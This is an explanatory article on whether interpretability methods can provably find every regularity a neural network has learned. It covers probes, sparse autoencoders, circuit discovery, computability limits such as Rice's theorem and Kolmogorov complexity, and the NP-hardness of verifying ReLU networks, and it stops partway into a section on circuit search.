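# Can interpretability methods provably find every regularity a neural network has learned?

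## What would it mean to find every regularity a network has learned?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that examines the inside of trained neural networks to explain what they do. The field exists because developers don't write a modern network's behaviour by hand, but design a training process that produces the mechanisms behind it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand those mechanisms. Most work in the field explains one behaviour of one network at a time. A more ambitious aim would be a single automated procedure that takes any trained network and returns all the structure behind its behaviour, with a proof that nothing is missing. Whether such a procedure can exist depends on what counts as structure and what "all" includes.

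### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function that turns one list of real numbers into another. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a graph in which each node performs a small operation. Some nodes multiply their inputs by constants and add a constant. Others apply an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The book's smallest example combines the two kinds of node to compute max(0, 2x + 1), which gives 7 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −2. Large networks stack many such units in layers.

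The constants are the network's weights, and together with the shape of the graph they determine the function completely. Anyone who has both can compute the output on any input, along with every intermediate value (an "activation"). Researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, which provides only the inputs and outputs.

Training sets a network's weights, usually by gradient descent. The weights start out random, and the network is given a batch of examples. A loss function measures how wrong its answers are, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change in the weights would reduce the loss fastest. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write one step as: new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights − η × gradient of the average loss. Here η is the step size, and λ sets an optional shrinkage of the weights towards zero.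 This step is repeated many times on fresh examples. The rule doesn't refer to concepts or algorithms. Structure in the final weights may be there because it lowered the loss, but it may also be left over from the random start or have arisen by accident.

### Three ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property of the input from a network's activations. To test whether a language model encodes grammatical tense, a researcher labels sentences by tense, records the activations they produce, and trains a probe to predict the labels from the activations. If a linear probe succeeds, it has located tense as a direction in the space of activations. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probing can only find concepts that somebody has already defined well enough to label, and that a successful probe shows the information is present without showing that the network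 uses it.

Sparse autoencoders produce candidate features (properties of the input) without anyone labeling or naming them first, which makes them much closer to automatic discovery than probing is. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents features as directions in its activations, and that it can hold more features than it has dimensions as long as each is rarely active. The autoencoder is a small two-layer network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches one feature. The dictionary depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have one. The sum also never quite equals the original activation, and the dictionary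 misses any structure in the difference.

In circuit discovery, a researcher picks a task, treats the network as a graph of components, and intervenes on them one by one. A typical intervention runs the model on "the capital of France is" but swaps in one component's activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The components and connections that matter for the task form the circuit, and the researcher then works out what each part does, largely by hand. Practitioners ask whether the circuit predicts what the full network does (faithfulness), whether it contains anything superfluous, and whether it includes everything that matters for the task (completeness). This kind of completeness covers only the task the researcher chose. Finding every circuit this way would require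 a list of all tasks, which nobody has.

### What counts as a regularity

Loosely, a regularity is a pattern in a network's behaviour or weights that lets someone describe or predict them better than chance or a naive estimate would. There are at least four ways to make this definition exact, and finding "every" regularity means something quite different under each.

A regularity can be defined as a true statement about a network's behaviour, as in formal verification, where researchers prove properties of programs. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), a property is an inequality that must hold between input and output for every input in a given set. Albarghouthi gives the example of a collision-avoidance network that should turn an aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left. Under this definition, it is clear what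 makes a regularity true, but not what it would mean to find every one. If an output never exceeds 5, it also never exceeds 6, and so on, so a list of all true statements has no end. Someone has to choose a language for the statements and decide which true ones to list separately.

A regularity can also be defined as anything in the data that lets us describe it more briefly. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the string will print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it compresses to a fixed fraction of its length. On this view, the shortest program that prints the data captures every regularity in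 it. The choice of programming language changes the length of that program by at most a constant.

Equating structure with compressibility has two drawbacks. The first, a result from computability theory, is that no program can find the shortest description of every data set. Grünwald's remedy is to use a less expressive description language in which the shortest description is computable, but some regular sequences will then look random. The second drawback is that a short description may not be enlightening. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also equate structure with compressibility, but they point out that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the file it compresses.

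Statisticians would more naturally define a regularity as a pattern that a test can distinguish from chance. Grünwald's lopsided string has about 2,000 ones, where a fair coin would give 5,000, plus or minus 50 or so, so counting the ones is enough to detect its regularity. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has exactly 5,000 ones, so the same count misses the pattern, although a test on neighbouring bits would detect it. "Every regularity" therefore has to mean every pattern that some test in a stated collection detects. If any test were allowed, every string would count as having a regularity, because the test "is it exactly this string?" would pick it out, and a random string would almost never match. A set of tests fixed in advance is called a test class, and much of what can be proved about completeness is relative to one.

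The newest definition comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from the guess people make when they know of no link between two quantities, which is that the average of the product equals the product of the averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. A regularity is then a reason to correct this guess. In their example from number theory, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, there would be about N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N. But they are related, because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. For pairs x and x + 1, the same guess is badly wrong, because one of the two is always even.

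For a network, the naive estimate treats internal quantities as unrelated, and each dependence that somebody notices revises the estimate. Finding every regularity means that no further argument would change it. Nobody can normally certify that this has happened. Christiano and colleagues concede that, without a proof, a new consideration could still completely change the twin-prime estimate. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* notes that it is generally hard to prove a lack of structure. Mathematicians treat the digits of π as random for most purposes, but have not proved even that each digit appears equally often in the long run.

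Only the definition based on the shortest description gives "every" a meaning nearly free of human choice, but no general program can find that description. The other definitions require someone to choose a language, a class of tests or a quantity to estimate before "every" has a meaning.

### A network that computes a parity

This matters even for a small network that takes ten binary inputs and reports whether the sum of three of them, say numbers 2, 5 and 9, is odd or even. The other seven are irrelevant. Barak and colleagues trained networks on this kind of task, some with only ten ReLU units. For every combination of settings they summarise, including three relevant inputs out of ten, at least five of 25 random runs reached 100 per cent accuracy at some learning rate.

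The arithmetic is easiest if each input is −1 or +1, because the parity is then the product x₂x₅x₉. To test whether input 2 alone predicts the output, we multiply x₂ by the output and average over all 1,024 possible combinations of inputs. Since x₂ times itself is 1, the product is x₅x₉, which is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The average is 0, so there is no correlation. Multiplying the output by x₂x₅ leaves x₉, and multiplying it by x₂x₅x₇ leaves x₇x₉, both of which also average 0. Only multiplying by x₂x₅x₉ cancels every factor, which gives a correlation of 1.

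None of the 10 single inputs or 45 pairs helps predict the output. Of the 120 triples, one predicts it perfectly and the other 119 don't help at all. Parity is a standard hard case for learning algorithms because finding two of the three correct positions is no better than finding none. An analyst who tests every single input and every pair will get 55 correct results and still find no regularity.

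The definitions identify the same regularity. As a statement, it is "the output equals x₂x₅x₉ on all inputs". As a description, it replaces a table of 1,024 output bits with a fixed sentence about parities and about 7 bits to specify one of 120 triples. Under the presumption of independence, the estimated average of the output times x₂x₅x₉ is 0, and noticing the triple corrects the estimate to 1.

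Yet this regularity is hard to find only with some tests. If an analyst takes any one input and flips its ten bits one at a time, the network's output changes only for bits 2, 5 and 9. Eleven evaluations therefore reveal a dependence that the 55 correlations missed. But flipping single bits can also miss regularities. If the network's output indicated whether all ten bits were on, and the analyst started with all of them off, no single flip would change the output.

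### Learned, or merely present

A learned regularity is one that the network's own computation uses because training selected for it, so not everything true of the parity network is learned. The triple qualifies, because a perfect match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Barak and colleagues note that under standard initialisations, the probability that a random, untrained network correlates appreciably with a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. Their result concerns large numbers of inputs, so it is only a guide for ten.

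Now suppose that some units in the middle of the network still depend slightly on input 7, left over from random initialization, and that later weights cancel its effect. A probe might well recover input 7 from the activations. This regularity is real, but it plays no part in the function the network computes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria for this distinction from earlier philosophical work. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if removing that information makes the network worse at its task, and if inserting it into a run where it does not belong predictably causes a mistake. Input 7 meets the first criterion, but the network does not use the information it carries. Meeting all three criteria shows that the network uses the information, but not that training selected for the mechanism. To show that, a researcher would also have to compare the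 trained network with its state before training, or train it again.

Two networks can give the same output on every input but compute it by different steps, so outputs alone cannot show what a network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from a stricter kind, where their intermediate steps also match. But trying to account for everything merely present in a network weakens what can be proved about it. ARC notes that a proof must allow for every way the network's parts interact, including interactions incidental to the behaviour, and that these allowances together make the guarantee weak.

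### Detectors and the order of quantifiers

Here, a detector is an automated procedure that takes a network and returns a list of regularities. It is sound if every regularity on the list is really in the network, complete if the list misses none of the intended kind, and halting if it always finishes. Any one of these properties is easy to achieve. A detector that always returns an empty list is sound and halts. One that returns all 1,023 possible parities of ten inputs is complete and halts, but 1,022 of its entries are false for the network above. A detector that tries candidates forever and prints each one it confirms may be sound and may eventually print every regularity, but its user never knows whether more will follow. The analyst who stopped at pairs had a sound, halting detector that was complete for pairs but not for triples.

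Verification researchers use these words a little differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* defines a complete verifier as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time, so completeness includes halting. Such verifiers exist, but they check whether a property supplied by the user holds, while a detector has to find the properties itself.

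The claim to prove or refute is that one program prints the right list for every network. The weaker claim, that for every network some program prints the right list, is trivially true, at least when the list is finite. For the parity network, a program that prints "2, 5, 9" is enough. For a large language model, the right list under any definition is a very long string, and some program contains that string and prints it, even though nobody knows which program it is. A lookup table does the same for any finite collection of networks. Grünwald's negative result has the same form as the stronger claim, since each data set has a shortest program but no single program finds it for all data sets. So a theorem that no detector exists must concern an infinite family of networks, and for a finite family the serious question is how much computation the search takes.

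Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar-sounding conclusion for a different reason. They argue that no general algorithm could feasibly find explanations that are optimal for all models, data and purposes, because what makes an explanation good depends on the concepts and goals of the person who receives it. That is a fair point about "optimal", but it does not rule out a complete list of regularities under a definition everyone has agreed on beforehand.

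### Existence, checking and finding

The demand for a universal detector runs together three questions that can have different answers.

It is not certain that every regularity has an explanation. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states the optimistic view as a no-coincidence principle, which holds that for every mathematical expression some argument adequately explains its value. One can doubt this principle, and a network could conceivably have some striking property for no reason.

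If an explanation is a proof, anyone can check it, because proofs are designed to be checkable. Christiano and colleagues describe a proof verifier as an efficient program that takes a statement and a candidate proof and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". They would like a counterpart for weaker arguments, called a heuristic estimator. It would take a set of arguments and always return a best guess, which could change when someone adds another argument. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

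Each program needs π as an input, which leaves open whether a search can find it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the organisation's plan along similar lines into defining what an explanation is, finding explanations that are specific enough, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. ARC expected progress on defining and checking explanations. It named finding them as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive story for why that should be tractable. According to ARC's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the agenda has since developed a good deal, so this assessment reflects an earlier stage of the work.

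The parity network shows that an explanation can be much harder to find than to check. If the network had a thousand inputs instead of ten, and its output still depended on only three of them, the explanation would still fit on one line, and twenty random test cases would expose almost any wrong triple. But an analyst with only correlation tests would have 166,167,000 triples to try.

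## Does computability theory rule out a universal detector?

A search through 166 million triples takes a long time, but it eventually finishes. Several writers have concluded from computability theory, which studies what computers can solve with unlimited time and memory, that no amount of searching would be enough for neural networks in general. They usually cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which is about programs. Whether it also applies to a network depends on how much memory the network has.

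### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The theorem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a finite list of rules and have an unlimited tape for memory. Turing machines can compute anything that ordinary computer programs can, so we can think of them as programs. The halting problem is to find a single program that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Running the program will eventually show that it stops, if it does, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it will run forever.

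Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the standard proof that no program solves the halting problem. Suppose a program H did. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if the program halts and stops if it doesn't. If we run D on its own text, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

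Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. Call a property behavioural if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Prints 5 on some input" is behavioural, while "is under 100 lines long" is not. Call it non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem is that no program can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting:

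1. Suppose a program R decides the property. Take a program L that loops forever on every input, and suppose that L lacks the property. (If L has it, swap "has" and "lacks" below.)
2. Because the property is non-trivial, some program G has it.
3. Pick any program p and input x. Write a new program Q that first runs p on x and, if that run ends, goes on to run G on whatever input Q received.
4. If p halts on x, then Q computes the same function as G, so Q has the property. If p never halts on x, then Q loops on every input, as L does, so Q lacks it.
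5. R's answer about Q therefore reveals whether p halts on x. Writing Q from p and x is a mechanical job, so R would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that people easily overstate Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides a non-trivial behavioural property for every function, but it does not prevent anyone from deciding that property for a particular function. It also doesn't apply to properties of how a program works inside, such as whether a network has two equal weights, or whether a probe can recover input 7 from its second layer on a given set of examples.

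### Where a network would keep its tape

A popular claim is that Rice's theorem rules out a universal detector for neural networks, as it does for programs in general. The essay *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) argues this by supposing an oracle that decides, for any language model and any prompt, whether the model will ever produce a sentence advocating violence. For any Turing machine, we can build a language model that simulates it, printing a harmless sentence for each step and one advocating violence if the machine halts. The oracle would then solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to whether an arbitrary model meets a non-trivial alignment condition, though they add that an enumerable set of systems provably does. If we replace the violent sentence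 with any other behavioural regularity, the same argument rules out a detector that is sound, complete and halting for all such models.

The argument is valid, but it depends on language models being able to simulate every Turing machine for as long as the machine runs. That takes unlimited memory, and it is unclear where a neural network would have it.

A recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at every step, could store a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number. For example, the binary fraction 0.1011 can hold the bits 1, 0, 1, 1. Halving it and adding either 0 or ½ puts a new bit at the front, and doubling it and subtracting the first bit removes that bit. Two such numbers can hold the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position. But a tape with a million symbols needs about a million binary digits, and a 16-bit number can hold at most 16.

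With unlimited precision, there is also no training algorithm that can determine a correct set of real-valued weights for every recurrent architecture, as Wiklicky (1993) proved in *On the Non-Existence of a Universal Learning Algorithm for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Such an algorithm would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of telling whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and no such method exists.

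Current language models are mostly transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A transformer that must answer immediately performs only a fixed number of steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results then place the problems it can solve in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by Boolean circuits of constant depth. If it can first write unlimited intermediate text (chain of thought), it can simulate any Turing machine by using the text as its tape.

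Later proofs of that result rely on milder assumptions. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists three for the first proof: arbitrary precision, positional encodings (extra inputs that mark each token's place), and "hard-max" attention, which uses only the best-matching tokens instead of blending all of them. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, showed that neither the precision nor the number of weights has to grow with the input. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, removed the need for hard-max attention and allowed for rounding, but their network's depth and width grow slowly with the length of the computation. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is accurate enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, so precision is not much of an obstacle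 for transformers.

The context window, the stretch of recent text the model can read, is a much bigger memory. Li and Wang prove that a transformer of fixed size with a window of length s(n), for inputs of length n, can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n). *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) packs L steps of the simulated machine into each token, which shortens the window by a factor of L, but the window must still grow with the memory the computation needs.

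If a model has a fixed context window, an algorithm can decide whether it will ever output a forbidden sentence. Suppose the model always picks the most likely next token. That token depends only on the window's contents, so once the same contents recur, the output repeats forever. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 100,000 tokens has 10^500,000 possible contents, so every run ends or starts repeating within that many steps. Checking that many steps is impossible in practice, but the existence of such an algorithm shows that Rice's theorem doesn't apply here.

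The missing memory can also be outside the context window. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, demonstrated this with a commercial model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They derived 2,027 rules that simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and found a single prompt under which the model applied every rule correctly. The model reads the front of a string, a simple loop adds its answer to the end, and the window moves along by one symbol. Some rules require the model to write two symbols instead of one. Without them the string could never grow, and the system would be weaker than a Turing machine. If the string can grow without limit, no procedure can determine for every input whether this one network will ever stop.

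*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) draws a similar division for inputs of unbounded length. In its analysis, transformers with finite precision accumulate errors and cannot reproduce certain Turing machines, while agents that combine such transformers with an execution module and a memory are Turing complete. Rice's theorem therefore applies to a network combined with unlimited memory. An agent that writes files to a disk comes closer to that than a chatbot with a fixed window, but real disks are also finite.

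Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, anticipates this reply and argues that the problem remains even when hardware is finite. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. The theorem is an obstacle to certifying a design for every possible size of machine at once, but not to finding out what a particular network does on a particular machine.

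### A fixed network can be enumerated

A network with 20 binary inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations. Anyone with white-box access can run the network on all of them and record every output and activation in a table. For a small network, this takes seconds. A program can then find all parities by comparing each of the 1,048,575 candidates with the table and reporting those that match. This program is sound, always halts, and is complete for parities.

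The same program works on any network with finitely many inputs, and for any finite test class whose tests it can run on the network's table, so it does not need a stored answer for each network. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out a universal detector for fixed networks.

The table is too large to check row by row. For 300 binary inputs it has about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades, tiny by current standards, can take about 10^1,888 forms. Agarwal (2026) writes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that checking a non-trivial property over all inputs is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures but "only" NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which information flows one way from input to output. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.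 Enumeration is the crudest way to attack them, and how far a cleverer search could get is a question for complexity theory.

### Real-valued and rounded networks

Enumeration also depends on rounding. In textbooks, inputs and weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits, and then even a small feedforward network runs into limits of computability. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) studies these limits for programs that receive a real number as a series of increasingly accurate fractions and must produce each part of their answer after reading finitely many of them. Such programs can compute only continuous functions, and a classifier is not continuous because its output jumps at the boundary between two classes. For example, if the boundary is at 0 and the input begins 0.00000, the program can't rule out a later nonzero digit,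 however many zeros it reads.

Boche and colleagues prove that no program can compute a classifier exactly if two of its classes come arbitrarily close to each other. A gap between the classes removes the problem. For example, if one class lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3, a program can tell them apart by comparing the input with 1.5.

The same difficulty would affect a detector of very simple regularities. No program can decide from approximations alone whether an arbitrary real number equals zero, so no program can decide whether two real-valued weights are equal, or whether a connection is absent or just very weak. If the weights are 16-bit numbers, a program can answer either question with one comparison.

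Recovering a network from examples of its behaviour is harder still. Boche and colleagues consider architectures with at least two layers and at least three units in the first. They show that for any learning algorithm, number of examples and margin of error, there is a network the algorithm can't recover. Whichever examples it receives, the weights it returns differ by more than the margin from every set of weights that computes the network's function. The proof uses pairs of networks that behave almost identically, but whose exact behaviours can only be produced by very different weights. A computable function of the data is continuous, so it can't jump from one set of weights to the other. This result limits black-box methods that require exact recovery. A detector with white-box access already has the weights, and even a black-box learner can match the training examples to within any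 fixed error.

Rounding removes most of these obstacles. If all weights and data are whole numbers, or fractions with a fixed number of decimal places, an algorithm can take any set of examples from a network of known architecture and return a network that matches it exactly on those examples. Every classifier on a bounded set of whole-number inputs is computable, since a program can store the answers. Boche and colleagues warn that their learning algorithms are theoretical and typically inefficient, and that undecidability returns if the whole-number inputs have no upper limit.

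They also caution that if the original real-valued problem is not computable, no program can determine in general where the rounded version is close to it. This matters when asking whether a network is right about a continuous world. It matters much less for interpretability, which has to explain the finite, rounded network that people actually run rather than its real-valued idealisation. Brösamle and Eckstein note that practical transformers round their activations to 16 or even 8 bits, often with little effect on performance.

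### Finding the shortest description

Enumerating a finite network doesn't help under one definition of "every regularity". If a regularity is anything that allows a shorter description, finding them all means finding the shortest possible description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints x and stops. For a neural network, x could be the list of its weights or the complete table of its outputs.

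A finite network gives a finite string x, which has a shortest program of length K(x). But no program can compute K(x) for every x. The proof goes back to Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase has nineteen syllables, so it seems to describe a number that, by definition, it cannot describe.

Bédard turns the paradox into a proof by replacing syllables with bits. Suppose a program M computes K(x) for any x. We can then choose a number B and write a program that goes through all strings in order, uses M to compute the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than B. Say the code for M and the loop takes 10,000 bits. The program must also contain B, which takes about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits, or about 30 bits for B = 20,000. So a program of about 10,030 bits prints a string that no program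 of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. The same argument works for an M of any length if B is large enough.

Although no program can handle all strings, some program does print the right answer for any single network. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, however, limits our ability to prove that such an answer is right. It applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, that proves no falsehoods. For each such system there is a number k₀, roughly the length in bits of a program that lists the system's theorems, such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than k₀" for any string x, even though the statement is true for all but finitely many strings. If there were such a proof, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the string it was about. That program would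 have at most k₀ bits, which contradicts the proof that the string needs more than k₀.

Bédard illustrates the theorem by guessing that the standard axioms of set theory have a complexity of 5,000 bits. Nearly every 6,000-bit string has a complexity above 5,000 bits, but if that guess is right, set theory cannot prove this for any of them. Suppose a network has a billion 16-bit weights, or 16 billion bits in total, and somebody has found a description half as long. Nobody could prove from those axioms that the network has no 6,000-bit description. Stronger axioms would raise the limit, but only by about as much information as they contain.

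Such a short description may not be enlightening either. For a parity network, the training code and random seed should be enough to reproduce every weight, but they don't explain how the network computes parity.

### What a search can still do

Once found, a shorter description is solid evidence of a regularity, because very few strings can be shortened by more than a few bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A string that can be shortened by k bits needs a program of at most n − k bits, and only 2^(n−k+1) − 1 such programs exist. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 2^(k−1) strings can be shortened by k bits. For k = 10, this is fewer than 1 in 512.

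The output table of the ten-input parity network has 1,024 bits, but a line of Python about 50 characters long (a little over 400 bits) can print it. Fewer than 1 in 2⁴⁹⁹ tables of that length can be shortened by 500 bits or more, so chance is not a serious explanation for the saving. The saving alone doesn't show which steps the network uses, however.

A program can also search for short descriptions mechanically by running all candidate programs in parallel. It gives every program of up to 1 bit one step, then every program of up to 2 bits two steps, and so on. Whenever a program prints x and stops, the search records it if it is shorter than the best so far. Every program that halts eventually gets enough steps to finish, so the search is certain to find the shortest description. Its estimate of K(x) never rises and eventually becomes exact.

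But we can never confirm from the search that the shortest program found so far is the shortest that exists. Some shorter programs will still be running, and any of them might yet print x. We also can't compute a time limit in advance, because that would let us solve the halting problem. The longest time that a program of up to n bits can run before it halts therefore grows faster than any computable function of n.

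The search is missing surprisingly little information. If we knew K(x), we could run all programs of exactly that length until one of them printed x. This search would eventually finish, though it could take absurdly long. For the network with a billion weights, we can write K(x) in about 34 bits.

### Martin-Löf's universal test

The statistical definition of a regularity leads to almost the same conclusion. Its weakness was that someone had to choose a class of tests, but in the 1960s the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf found a way to include practically every test. He defined a test as a program that lists the strings it rejects as non-random at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. At level m it may reject at most 1 in 2^m of the strings of any given length, so a random string has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected at level 10.

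We can put all such tests in a numbered list and combine them into one. The combined test rejects a string at level m if test number 1 rejects it at level m + 1, or test number 2 at level m + 2, and so on. It therefore rejects at most a share 1/2^(m+1) + 1/2^(m+2) + … = 1/2^m of strings at level m, which makes it a valid test. It is universal in the sense that it detects anything test number j can detect, with a loss of at most j levels. Up to a constant, the highest level at which it rejects a string equals the number of bits saved by replacing the string with the shortest program that prints it when given its length.

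This combined test is about as close to a universal detector as computability theory allows. Its false alarm rate can be set as low as one likes, and it finds every regularity that any test of this kind would find by a wide enough margin. In practice the required margin is a problem, because for a table of 1,024 bits the loss of j levels can easily erase the whole signal. The combined test can reject a string after finitely many steps, but it never halts and accepts one, because a string it hasn't rejected yet may need more time. Limiting each program's running time would make the search finite, but the test could then miss regularities that take longer to compute.

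## How hard is the search in a finite network?

Enumeration is feasible only for very small networks, so a practical detector would need a faster way to find the same regularities from the weights. Complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives good reason to think that no method is fast for every network, even if the detector looks for only one regularity.

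### Checking an answer and finding one

A problem is in the class P if an efficient program solves every case of it. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that an efficient program can check. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such evidence. Deciding whether a formula is false under every assignment is in coNP, because a single assignment that makes the formula true shows that the answer is "no".

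An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. An efficient program for one NP-hard problem would give efficient programs for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it, and hardness results normally depend on this assumption or a closely related one.

The next level up, Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" One example is whether a network contains a small circuit that gives the same output as the full network on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit is a coNP problem.

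Some hard problems become manageable when one number in them is small. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two NP-complete questions about graphs. The first asks for k nodes that together touch every link, and a program can answer it in about 2^k steps times the size of the graph. This comes to about a billion steps for k = 10 and a graph of size one million. The second asks for k nodes that are all linked to each other, and every known method has k in the exponent of the graph's size. Trying every set of ten among a million nodes would take about 10⁵³ attempts. The first problem is fixed-parameter tractable, and the second almost certainly isn't. A problem is hard to approximate if even a nearly optimal answer is intractable to find.

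### A formula written as a network

We can turn a formula into a network whose behaviour reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. Take three variables a, b and c, and a formula with four clauses that must all hold: "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c", and "not a or not c". Let each variable be an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each clause one ReLU unit:

- a or b: u₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b)
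- a or not b: u₂ = max(0, b − a)
- not a or c: u₃ = max(0, a − c)
- not a or not c: u₄ = max(0, a + c − 1)

Each unit is 1 if its clause fails and 0 if it holds. A fifth unit computes the output, max(0, 1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃ − u₄), which is 1 if all four clauses hold and 0 otherwise. So the regularity "the output is always zero" is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. This formula is unsatisfiable because if a is 0, one of the first two clauses fails whatever b is, and if a is 1, one of the last two fails whatever c is.

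Changing the last clause to "not b or not c" makes u₄ = max(0, b + c − 1), which moves a single connection from input a to input b. The output is now 1 for a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, and still 0 for the other seven inputs. With three variables, we can find the exception by trying all eight cases, but with 100 variables the only exception might be one input in 10³⁰.

Formulas with two variables per clause, like this one, are always easy to solve. With three per clause, satisfiability is NP-complete, and the same construction works. A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses becomes a network with 1,201 ReLU units, which a program can write down almost instantly. An efficient detector that reported "the output is always zero" exactly when it was true would solve satisfiability, and P would equal NP. The test class here has only one member, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of regularities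 to look for.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses almost the same construction to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying here means determining whether any input within stated limits produces an output within stated limits. The network in the proof counts the clauses that hold, and the question is whether the count can reach the total number of clauses. The paper also covers inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1, but the gadget it describes for this doesn't work as printed, because it accepts 0.5 as well. An easy repair is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero, which for x between 0 and 1 happens only when x is 0 or 1.

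Barceló and colleagues show more generally that a program can efficiently convert any Boolean circuit into an equivalent ReLU network. NOT x becomes max(0, 1 − x), and an AND of n inputs becomes max(0, sum of the inputs − (n − 1)). Questions about what a Boolean circuit computes are therefore no easier to answer about ReLU networks.

White-box access doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham describe a folklore belief in cognitive science that networks offer a shortcut to theories of the mind because researchers can observe and perturb every part of them. The formula network is completely observable, and anyone can read the clauses off its weights, but finding out whether it ever outputs 1 may still take an enormous search.

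### Searching for circuits

Circuit discovery adds a second search, over parts of the network. A network with N neurons has 2^N sets of neurons, and any of them might be the circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard this search is in multilayer perceptrons, the feedforward networks that also form part of every standard transformer.

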